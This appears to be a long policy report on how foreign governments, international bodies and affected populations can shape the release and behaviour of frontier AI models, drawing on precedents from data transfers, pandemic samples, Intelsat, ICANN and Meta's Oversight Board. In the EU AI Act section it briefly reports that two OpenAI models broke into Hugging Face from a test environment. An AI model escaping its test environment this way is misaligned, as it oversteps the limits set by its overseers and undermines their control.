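noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, objects that the review court sits inside the Justice Department and rests on an order that Trump can change at any moment. Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) suggests that a similar order could restore the trade commission's independence, but sees little good faith on either side. Officials sound calmer. At a conference in November 2026, a Commission official said the ruling mainly affected the commercial side of the framework and not government access to data, according to Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. More than 3,700 organisations use the framework, Latombe's appeal is pending, and Schrems's lawyers have been drafting a new challenge.

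By November 2025 the American system had received only one qualifying complaint and had not yet decided it, according to MLex's *US civil liberties board to review data-framework redress after complaint decision* (2025). Perhaps few Europeans know about the system, or perhaps few see the point of complaining to a body that won't tell them what it found. The order's limits on collection may matter more than the court does, though outsiders can't easily check whether agencies respect them. Still, this is the only case in which foreigners seeking protection from American surveillance have obtained a binding decision-maker, and they got it because a European court could interrupt American companies' business.

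### Indonesia's flu samples

Indonesia had no such market to close in 2007, but it could withhold samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus, which had caused more recorded human deaths there than in any other country. For decades, national laboratories had sent flu samples free of charge to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), which shared them with vaccine makers. Indonesia then learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking. In a pandemic, rich countries would have bought most of the doses. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending samples and claimed sovereignty over the country's viruses.

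Indonesia withheld the samples to gain access to vaccines, but doing so was risky. Scientists needed the samples to see whether the virus was becoming able to spread between people, and Indonesians would have been among the first to suffer if scientists had missed the change. Critics abroad accused the minister of endangering everyone. But many developing countries backed Indonesia, and the WHO's members began negotiating that year.

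In May 2011, WHO member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. A vaccine maker that wants flu virus samples from the WHO's network must now sign a contract that includes at least two commitments from a list. It can, for example, give the WHO about a tenth of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, reserve a similar share at affordable prices, or license its technology to manufacturers in poorer countries. Together, companies that use the network also pay a yearly contribution equal to half its running costs.

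Nobody knows yet how well the contracts will work, because no flu pandemic has happened since. The framework doesn't cover Covid-19, and poorer countries waited months longer than richer ones for vaccines against it. In 2025 the WHO's members adopted a broader pandemic agreement but left the terms for sharing samples and benefits to a later annex.

Indonesia's influence also depended on holding physical samples of the virus. Laboratories can now make some vaccines from a genetic sequence that anyone can download, and the 2011 contracts don't clearly cover sequences. A country that wants to bargain with AI developers has the same problem with data, because its newspapers, forums and government websites are probably in the training sets already and it can't take them back. Minerals, electricity and sites for data centres are easier to withhold.

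### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to use access to a market to regulate foreign AI developers. It covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and its main aim is to protect people there. Developers must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what they need to know, follow a policy on European copyright, and publish a summary of their training material. Those based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

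Developers of the most capable models have more duties because the law treats these models as a "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, unless they count as a systemic risk.

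Under these rules, a developer can release a model in Europe on the day it chooses, without permission, and argue with the regulator later. The Commission still has a right to early notice, which is more than most foreign governments get from the American process.

Most of these duties applied from August 2025, but for a year the Commission could do little more than ask companies to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed a voluntary code on how to do so (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026).

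The office had occasion to use these powers almost at once. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from a test environment. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post. On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that this "was not as simple as the title may suggest". On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously linked a recall to particular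 incidents in public.

In late November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to take stronger action, up to fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. No developer has yet had to withdraw anything because of the act, though four months is too short to call it ineffective.

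People outside Europe may also gain from the EU's AI Act. A developer that fixes a safeguard to comply with the act will often fix it for everyone, because running two versions costs money. Anyone may complain to the EU's AI Office about a suspected breach, and the right doesn't seem to depend on living in the EU. But the act requires developers to assess risks to the EU, so the office would have little reason to intervene over a danger that affected only Ghana.

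### The EU's request for Mythos

The Commission found it harder to get access to a model than to restrict one. In April 2026 Anthropic announced an earlier version of Mythos and gave it to a small group of mostly American companies. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that by May the Commission had been trying for weeks, without success, to get the model so it could study it to protect Europe, while OpenAI was sharing its own hacking model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Regnier as saying that once the enforcement powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos.

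European Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco at the end of May. Any final decision would probably need US government approval, a person familiar with the talks said in the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*. Within days, Anthropic had agreed to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

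After the June directive, the Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). A day after Washington lifted them, the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer had still not led to access (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026). On 10 September, three months after chosen partners received Mythos 5, Regnier announced that ENISA had the model and was testing it (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

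The Commission's new powers may have helped ENISA get the model, which it received within six weeks of their taking effect. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers took effect, and Britain's testing institute had worked on Fable 5 before launch without such a law. It is also doubtful that the act covers a model that a company offers only to chosen partners, most of them outside the EU. The EU could threaten to fine Anthropic, but it could not overrule an American export order. In *Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, treats the June cut-off as the arrival of a long-feared "kill switch" and calls for more European autonomy.

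### Grok in South-East Asia and Meta in Kenya

Countries with much smaller markets than the EU's have also acted alone. In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same the next day after judging the company's replies to its warnings inadequate. Within a week X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, on condition that X kept its promises.

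The two blocks were only part of the pressure, since regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations in the same week. Users could easily evade the blocks with software that hides their location. Indonesia's block also couldn't stop a man in Texas from digitally undressing an Indonesian woman in a photograph. X's change to the product applied to users everywhere, so it protected her much better than the block did.

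In April 2025 Kenya's High Court let a lawsuit against Meta proceed, rejecting the company's argument that Kenyan courts had no power over it. One of the plaintiffs, Abrham Meareg, is the son of an Ethiopian chemistry professor who was the target of hostile Facebook posts before gunmen killed him in November 2021. Meareg sued in Nairobi with another Ethiopian, Fisseha Tekle, and a Kenyan legal group. They argue that Facebook's algorithms spread hatred during Ethiopia's civil war, and they want a fund of about $2.4 billion for victims and changes to how Facebook promotes posts.

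The ruling settled only who may hear the case, not whether Meta is liable. Still, it gave Ethiopians a court in a third country where they could seek redress, because Facebook's moderators for the region had worked in Nairobi. Similar suits against AI developers would be easier in places where those companies have offices or contractors. If the claimants win, they could have difficulty collecting the money, since most of Meta's assets are in the United States and an American judge might have to agree to enforce the award.

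### Small markets and trade retaliation

A developer that dislikes a country's terms can leave. After Canada passed a law to make large platforms pay for news, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there in August 2023. Canada has 40 million fairly rich customers and could not change Meta's decision, so a country of two million has little hope of doing so alone. Small states can do better together. Malta could not have pressed Washington into creating a review court by itself, but because the EU did, a Maltese citizen can use the court on the same terms as a German one.

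Size isn't always enough when the home government joins the dispute. In February 2025 President Trump told officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burden American companies. In June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In August he threatened to impose more tariffs on countries with such rules and to limit exports of American chips to them. Under that threat, a government that regulates a model to protect its people may reduce their access to the chips they need to run one.

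Indonesia used its control of something valuable very well in 2007, but it had less room to bargain in 2025. As part of a deal that cut a threatened American tariff from 32 to 19 per cent, it agreed to recognise the United States as a country that protects personal data adequately. The EU had twice withheld the same recognition, and the United States set up a review court in response.

The EU has also eased its rules slightly, postponing the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as systems that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. American officials and companies had pushed for looser rules, but so had European industry, so it's unclear how much foreign pressure contributed to the delay. The duties on developers of general-purpose models, which bother American companies most, took effect on time.

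### Open weights

Market rules work on a seller who wants to stay in the market, but an open-weight model may have no seller that regulators can reach. In January 2025 Italy's data regulator ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's models and run them.

Refusing a model also does little against the danger that worries governments most, because criminals abroad can still use it to attack the country's banks. If the developer hosts the model, it can at least cut off the attacker. Border controls suit pesticides because the harm happens where people spray them. Controls on a frontier model mostly protect people from use by the country's own residents, as Indonesia's did, unless they lead the developer to change the model for everyone.

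### Governments that refuse what their people want

In 2002, with nearly three million Zambians short of food, their government turned down American maize because some of it was genetically modified. It feared that the maize would harm people's health, and that farmers would lose European customers if the grain spread into local fields. Americans had been eating the same maize for years, and several neighbouring countries accepted it once it was milled and could not be planted. Hungry villagers broke into at least one store to get it. The Cartagena Protocol was not yet in force, but it would have supported the government's right to refuse seed whether or not the people living there agreed.

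Governments will sometimes refuse AI models for worse reasons than Zambia's. In June 2021 the Nigerian government suspended Twitter two days after the company deleted a post by the president, and kept it blocked for seven months. Officials said they were protecting the country from disorder, while millions of Nigerians lost a service they used for business and for criticising the government. A regional court of West African states later ruled that the ban had violated Nigerians' freedom of expression.

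## The view that countries should share seats in an international body

Some governments and scholars want foreign states to help decide whether a model is released, through an international body where they would have seats alongside the developer's home government. A country that sets rules at its own border acts after others have made that decision. A shared body appeals most to countries whose markets are too small to give them leverage over a developer.

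A seat may carry a vote, a veto, a right to inspect, or only a right to speak, so countries that all look represented to an outsider may hold very different powers. Intelsat, an organisation that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, used all four. Its American member could block any decision. The others voted in proportion to the money they put in, and members of the governing committee could inspect the records of any costs that a member charged to the organisation. The founding *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) also allowed a government that had signed but not yet approved it to send an observer for a few months, who could speak but not vote.

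### Equal votes on the Canadian border

The International Joint Commission handles disputes over the waters that the United States and Canada share. A 1909 treaty created it with three commissioners from each country. A majority is four votes, so neither country's commissioners can win a vote without persuading at least one from the other country. Dams that raise the water level across the border generally need the commission's approval. It can only give advice on pollution, and only when the governments ask.

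In the 1970s the United States and Canada asked the International Joint Commission about the Garrison Diversion Unit, a project Congress had authorised in 1965 to irrigate dry farmland in North Dakota with water from the Missouri River. *The International Law Aspects of the Garrison Diversion Project* puts the plan at 250,000 acres, about three-quarters of it in the basins of two rivers that flow into Canada. Manitoba feared that the water would bring foreign fish, parasites and farm chemicals, and it later had similar fears about the Minot pipeline.

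Brandson and Olson took part in the case they describe in *The International Joint Commission and Mid-continent Water Issues*, one as a Manitoba official and the other as an elected politician in North Dakota. The two governments referred the dispute to the commission in 1975, after construction had begun. Specialists from Manitoba, Minnesota and North Dakota worked together on the technical studies, and the commission held eight public hearings around the basin. In 1977 it recommended that the United States not build the parts of the project that would send Missouri water towards Canada until both governments agreed that proven methods would remove the risk of spreading harmful species, or that the risk no longer mattered.

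If Washington followed this advice, Canada would have a veto over part of an American project. The American commissioners supported it even though their own government was paying for the work. The only separate opinion came from a Canadian who wanted water quality targets for more rivers. Brandson and Olson take this as proof that commissioners can put nationality aside. Although it is only one case, it was a hard test of whether they could.

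Both governments accepted the report. From 1981 their officials discussed what kind of water treatment would satisfy Canada, but they never agreed. Construction stopped in 1984. The US Congress then redesigned the project in the *Garrison Diversion Unit Reformulation Act of 1986*, which cut the irrigation to 130,940 acres. Town water from the Missouri could enter the Hudson Bay basin, which includes both rivers, only after the Interior Secretary had found that its treatment met the 1909 treaty. The Act also withheld money for one large dam until consultations with Canada had "reached a conclusion satisfactory to the Secretary of State". American law now addressed Canada's objection, but American officials would judge whether it had been met. The commission's work was only part of the reason for these changes, because Congress was also hearing complaints about the economics of irrigation,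 the purchase of land and environmental damage at home.

This gave more protection to people who had no vote in the United States, but it has proved hard to repeat. The governments could have referred the Minot pipeline to the commission but did not, so Manitoba went to court in Washington. Congress authorised a successor to Garrison in 2000, and North Dakota, still unhappy about 1977, firmly opposes another referral. Brandson and Olson suspect that Garrison was the last serious use of the treaty to settle a dispute. If governments control which cases a joint body hears, they can withhold the ones they expect to lose.

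### Comsat's majority in Intelsat

An equal split of seats works for two neighbouring countries. But the United States was unlikely to accept one vote among a hundred on satellite communications, a technology it led, so Intelsat weighted its members' votes.

Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, in 1962 as a private, for-profit company that would also represent the United States in a global satellite system. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors. According to Shifflet (1985), in *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and INTELSAT*, American officials expected Comsat to stay in charge indefinitely. Both the company and the government wanted the system running quickly, under American leadership and ahead of the Soviet Union.

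Under the 1964 terms, each member paid a share of the costs based on its expected traffic and cast the same percentage of the votes. Comsat had 61 per cent and its partners together had 39, including 8.4 for Britain and 6.1 each for France and West Germany. Important decisions needed 12.5 points more than the largest member held, or 73.5 per cent at the start. Comsat could therefore block any decision alone, but its partners could block Comsat only if most of them voted together. When certain decisions on budgets, contracts or launches had stalled for 60 days, the required margin fell to 8.5 points. Britain's share was slightly below that, so Comsat still needed the support of at least two partners.

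Comsat also managed the system, so it recommended what to buy and placed the contracts. The rules favoured the best equipment at the best price, and American firms had a large lead. Shifflet reports that foreign firms received 2.3 per cent of the contract value for the second generation of satellites and 4.6 per cent for the third. Poorer countries did worse in the vote because forecasts relied on existing cable traffic, so a country with few cables started with a tiny share. The agreement also limited all later members to a combined 17 per cent.

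The permanent agreement reduced Comsat's power. It came into force on 12 February 1973, according to the UN Treaty Series' *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). Every state now had one vote in an assembly, though the assembly mostly made recommendations. The board ran the organisation, and the agreement let no governor cast more than 40 per cent of its votes. A major decision needed either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. A member with 40 per cent could still block most decisions, but the others could overrule it if no more than two governors took its side.

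The Cato Institute's *Great Satellite Shootout* records that Comsat managed Intelsat until 1979 and that its ownership share later fell to 23 per cent. By then Intelsat had 109 members and had cut its rates a dozen times in twenty years. Intelsat served foreigners' interest in access well, but protecting them from harm was hardly an issue because communications satellites pose little danger to people on the ground.

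### Advice from governments at ICANN

ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates the internet's names and addresses. It did this for years under a contract with the US Commerce Department. In March 2014 the department announced that it would give up its oversight role, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016, according to Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability*. The department's condition was that neither governments nor an intergovernmental organisation could lead the replacement, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining the Multi-stakeholder Plan for Transitioning the Internet Assigned Number Authority*.

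Foreign governments therefore kept their seats on the Governmental Advisory Committee. Digital Watch's *GAC discussions on issues related to ICANN accountability and new ICANN bylaws* describes two kinds of advice. ICANN's board must take any advice from the committee into account and give reasons if it decides otherwise. If the committee agrees on advice without a formal objection from any government, the board needs 60 per cent of its members to reject it, and must then look for a solution that both sides accept. ICANN's *Annex 11* (2016) specifies that this creates no new duty to carry out the advice.

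The committee does have one firmer power. It is one of five groups in a body that must approve changes to ICANN's most important bylaws, according to Digital Watch's *GAC sessions on the implementation of new bylaws*. The handover also made governments more equal, mainly because the United States gave up its special role and now sits on the committee like any other government.

Advice from governments delayed the American company Amazon's bid for the address ending ".amazon" by about six years. Brazil and Peru objected to the application, and in 2013 ICANN's governmental advisory committee advised against it after the United States stopped blocking a consensus. ICANN turned Amazon down the next year. Amazon won an independent review in 2017, and ICANN gave it the name in 2019 although Brazil still objected. The committee's advice counted as a consensus only because Washington chose not to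 object.

### What exists for AI

Governments have set up or proposed several bodies for AI. None of the five main ones has the power to delay a release.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every region, who serve in a personal capacity and don't speak for governments. The UN (2026) published the panel's preliminary report on 1 July, with a full report due in 2027. The panel warned that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do, and that by the time evidence of a danger is clear it may be too late to act. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said science cannot currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The report has some protective value, since a ministry in Accra gets the same assessment as one in Washington without paying for it. But the panel reviews the research as a whole and doesn't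 rule on particular models. Within ten weeks of its report, OpenAI had widened access to GPT-5.6 and launched GPT-6 Astra.

Five days after the report, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly had created in 2025 and in which every state has a seat. The UN (2026) chose co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia, received more than 1,500 written submissions, and scheduled sessions on both interests, "bridging AI divides" and safety. The Dialogue's mandate, as quoted in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", and it has no power to bind anyone.

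The two-day meeting produced statements and priorities. Secretary-General António Guterres named four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, says participants supported science-based cooperation but mentions no decision. Governments will meet again in New York in May 2027.

China has proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization. When Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in Shanghai in July 2025, Beijing described its work as cooperation on innovation, help for countries that are behind, and coordination of rules. Such a body would mainly serve access to AI and would have no authority to hold back a Chinese developer's open weights. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a Chinese-led programme, still listed the organisation as a proposal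 that November. The report calls for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance and criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking. Its contributors include specialists from Brazil and Sri Lanka, but also Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, which all develop AI models. A Chinese company and its government can share an interest in international rules, as an American company and its government can in avoiding them.

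The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is smaller and more technical. The United States launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 with Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Kenya was the only African founder, and China was not among the founders. Members compare ways of testing models and have run some tests together. Membership does not give an institute the right to see unreleased models. The British institute gets early access through its own arrangements with companies, which the US government briefly tried to interrupt in September.

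The newest proposal came on 30 November 2026, when the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and the African Union, so the compact could bring both main home governments together with some of the states they affect. G20 members act by consensus, and their declarations are not legally binding. Even without a veto, affected states would benefit from incident disclosure if they got the information soon enough to use it.

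### Why Washington objects

The US government doesn't accept that other countries need seats in an international body on AI. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected international bodies' attempts at "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He argued that nations should stay independent and that their leaders should cooperate directly. When the General Assembly approved the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat said the panel went beyond the UN's mandate and warned against giving authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments could influence.

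Parts of this argument are strong. A council with real votes would let China vote on the release of American models, and governments that jail their critics would help decide what counts as a safe chatbot. Member states might also vote for a delay to help their own companies. A body that met once a year could not keep up with developers, and if it had a veto, people abroad would lose access to useful models. The worry predates the current administration. The Obama administration, which wanted the internet to stay open, set the condition that kept governments from taking over the American role at ICANN.

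The objection applies much less to the scientific panel, which cannot control anything. Kratsios's alternative, direct cooperation between leaders, offers little to a country that Washington has no reason to talk to.

### What poorer countries want from a seat

*Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven G7 countries had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred other states had joined none. The Global Dialogue has since given those states somewhere to speak. At the launch of the Independent Scientific Panel's report, Guterres promised "every nation at the same table" and said that the longer AI advanced without shared rules, the less say governments and people would have in the outcome (UN, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

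Researchers who work on poorer countries doubt that shared seats are enough. Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024), in *Voice and Access in AI*, treat having a voice in AI governance and having access to AI as separate needs, and find that most of Africa, Latin America and South and South-East Asia is largely excluded from both. They want arrangements that let these countries take part while meeting the security concerns of the states that build frontier models. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, expect advanced AI to do the most harm where state institutions are weak, armed conflict is common and economies depend on cheap labour. Companies that once sent work abroad may automate it and bring it home. They therefore argue that general concern about AI is not enough, and that people who care about these countries should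 use whatever means they have to influence how developers build it.

By that standard, a forum for sharing good practice does not provide representation, because a delegate can attend every session without affecting any AI model. Chesterman's essay supports this conclusion for a different reason. Private firms largely decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it, so even a strong intergovernmental council would have little to vote on unless some government first took control of those decisions. Chesterman was the principal researcher for the UN advisory body that proposed the panel and the Dialogue, and so has no obvious reason to understate the value of the UN's work.

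Still, the International Joint Commission also gave only advice in 1977, and the American and Canadian governments acted on it. They had asked one question about one project before builders reached the disputed part, and a treaty already forbade pollution that harmed the other country. The UN panel might have similar influence if a home government asked it about a particular model before release and promised to respond to its findings. The government would have to want the panel's advice, and Washington currently does not. Even then, foreigners would have influence only through experts, or through delegates whom many of them never chose.

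### Could others do what Comsat's partners did?

Intelsat is the encouraging precedent, since foreign governments began with little power over a technology that one country dominated and gained much more. Only some of the conditions that helped them apply to AI.

Comsat first planned to own the satellites and lease channels to each foreign government under a separate deal. In December 1962 the West Europeans agreed to negotiate only as a group. They could insist on this because most international calls crossed the North Atlantic, and a satellite link to Europe needed somebody there to receive the signal. Comsat had to offer them part of the ownership. An AI company doesn't need a foreign partner in this way. It can run a frontier model in Virginia and sell it to users in Lagos without the Nigerian government's agreement, and if Nigeria blocks the model, it works just as well for everyone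 else.

The closest equivalent in AI to a European ground station is the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwanese factories make most of those chips, and South Korean firms make much of the memory. Those governments could in principle ask for a say over releases in return for their cooperation. So far Washington has brought allies into Pax Silica without giving them that say. Taiwan also relies on the United States for weapons, which makes it a cautious negotiator. Most of the countries that Abungu and colleagues worry about supply nothing that a developer would struggle to replace.

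The Europeans also had alternatives. In the late 1960s France and West Germany were developing a regional satellite system, European industry proposed another, and the Soviet Union was building its own. American officials feared that partners would leave. Today the alternatives are Chinese open-weight models or those from Mistral in France, which give foreign governments some influence over the terms of access but do much less to protect their populations. A country that threatens to switch to open weights may get a better price or a faster licence, but the threat can't push an American developer to strengthen its safeguards, because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

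The 1964 terms had an expiry date, too. They required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969 and the United States to call a conference soon afterwards. When 98 countries met that year, nearly all except the United States wanted to replace Comsat as manager. The American ambassador said the United States had never used its veto and never would, and a European delegate asked why the veto then had to be in the agreement. Japan and Australia broke the deadlock in 1970 with the compromise that became the 40 per cent limit. Governments could easily copy the expiry date, and an ally that joins an American-led coalition on poor terms could at least insist that those terms lapse after two years.

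The American side was also divided. According to Shifflet, Comsat wanted to keep its position, while the State Department was ready to concede more for the sake of international cooperation. In AI, the positions of company and government are reversed. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have called for an American-led coalition, while the White House rejects international control. The companies can lobby for a body like Intelsat, but they can't sign a treaty to create one.

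Even with these advantages, Comsat's partners waited nearly nine years for the permanent terms. In that time Intelsat went through four generations of satellites, and American firms did most of the work on each.

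## The view that people should be asked directly

Comsat's partners won votes for governments, which was probably good enough for international phone calls but is less satisfactory for a technology that a government can turn against its own population. Apart from lawsuits, most of the mechanisms so far give people abroad a say only through their state. Some political theorists, campaigners and technology companies would rather ask them directly, through surveys, assemblies or community consent.

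### When a government doesn't speak for its people

Myanmar is the clearest case. The Oversight Board, a panel that reviews decisions by Facebook's parent company, Meta, acknowledges in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* that Facebook's failure to deal with hate speech contributed to human rights violations during the genocide of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Myanmar's army drove the Rohingya out in 2017, and the state had long denied most of them citizenship. If the United States had followed the Espoo procedure and warned the affected state that Facebook was dangerous there, the warning would have gone to the government whose army was doing the killing. That government would also have held any seat in an international body and any right to refuse the product.

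A frontier model could make it easier for a government to find its critics, because it can read and sort millions of messages. Such a government would want access to the model, while its critics would want protection from the government. Under a rule of prior informed consent, the government would consent on its critics' behalf. Even notifying the government could hurt them, by tipping off a security service that hacks exiles' phones. Exiles are especially badly placed because they often can't vote where they live, and the government that claims to speak for them is the one they fled.

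Democratic governments also fail to represent some of their people. Ireland's reply to the Espoo committee left out the harm that its own radiation institute had predicted. A majority can also outvote a minority every time. *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023) describes how Indigenous peoples, long governed by states that had taken their land, formed their own intercontinental organisations in the 1970s. Their lobbying helped create a permanent forum on Indigenous issues at the United Nations in 2000, where they could speak for themselves.

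One objection is that an unelected panel represents nobody either. Voters can't remove a thousand people whom a company recruited online the way they can remove a government, and the organiser picks the questions. Unlike a panel, a government can also act on an answer by blocking a service or passing a law. Local bodies have the same problem. An ocean fertilisation experiment off Haida Gwaii, in British Columbia, went ahead with the consent of only one of the islands' two Haida band councils, and many Haida rejected it as an act of bad faith.

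This is a good argument against letting a panel overrule an elected government. It is much weaker where nobody elected the government, because the choice is then between two unelected bodies, and the government also uses secret police to coerce its people. A randomly chosen panel also claims less authority than a government. It offers evidence of what people would say if asked, which is useful whatever philosophers conclude about who is owed a say. But the evidence will be poorest in the worst autocracies, where people may be too frightened to answer honestly.

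### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook announced the Oversight Board in 2018, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020. It has 21 members from around the world, none of them elected by Meta's users. Under the plan in Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), the company picked a small first group, which helped choose more members. After that, the Board would lead the selection and a trust would make the formal appointments. Three of the five co-chairs who signed the Board's report for 2024 were law professors at American universities. Meta funds the Board through the trust and can't withdraw the money if it dislikes a ruling, but it decides whether to add more. In May 2026 it extended the funding through 2028 (Tolomia 2026, in Quartz).

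Meta has promised to obey its Oversight Board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up. The Board can only make recommendations on wider policy, and Meta has to respond to them publicly within 60 days. In June 2023, the Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta removed the video but declined the Board's recommendation to suspend his accounts, so Cambodians who needed protection from him got only the binding part of the decision.

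The Oversight Board says Meta has implemented about three-quarters of its recommendations, a figure that seems to include work in progress and things Meta says it was already doing. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021, of which published information showed that Meta had fully carried out 60 and partly carried out 47.

The Board also decides few cases compared with the number of people who want its help. In 2024 it received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. A third of the appeals came from the United States and Canada, and 3 per cent came from sub-Saharan Africa.

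One decision by Meta's Oversight Board did change the rules for people whose own government would never have asked for the change. In July 2022 a Facebook user posted a cartoon of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, with his beard forming a fist around a chained woman. The caption included "marg bar Khamenei", literally "death to Khamenei", which Iranian protesters often use to mean "down with Khamenei". A moderator removed the post as a threat. Facebook barred the user from posting for a week and from posting in groups for 30 days, and an automated system closed the user's appeal without review.

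Meta restored the post once the Board had picked the case, but only as a newsworthy exception to its rules. The Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023) held on 9 January that the post had never broken the rules, and said that Meta should allow the slogan during protests in Iran. The Board had taken public comments and paid for research into how Iranians used the phrase. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran’s Supreme Leader* records that the company changed its guidance on 23 January. Instagram posts containing the slogan then rose by 29 per cent across the same pages, groups and accounts.

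This was representation of a sort, but it came late. By the time Meta restored the post, more than a month after its author wrote it, the author had served out both restrictions and the official "National Day of Hijab and Chastity", which critics used for protests, had passed. The large protests over the death of Jina Mahsa Amini in police custody began in September 2022, four months before Meta changed its guidance. The Board also had no influence over the Iranian state, which had banned Facebook since 2009 and blocked Instagram that September. People in Iran needed software to get around the censors before they could post or read the speech the Board had protected.

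Meta's Oversight Board has no say in most of Meta's decisions. Its cases are about posts and, since a pilot in 2026, accounts. It came closest to a product launch with Community Notes, a feature that lets users add context to other people's posts. According to Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Meta wanted advice on what to consider when taking the feature abroad, but the company still decided whether to expand and how to use the advice. In October 2026 the Board was still identifying errors after Meta had made them. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reports that it criticised Meta for acting against ad accounts linked to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during an election campaign without involving specialist reviewers. No other platform has set up a similar body.

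### Asking people how a model should behave

AI companies have mostly asked the public about how their models answer. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that organises public input on technology, to gather principles for a chatbot from roughly 1,000 Americans, without consulting any foreign population. Anthropic then trained a test model on these principles. The political theorist Hélène Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the test model gave less biased answers in some areas than the standard model, whose principles Anthropic's own staff had written. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had adopted one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights.

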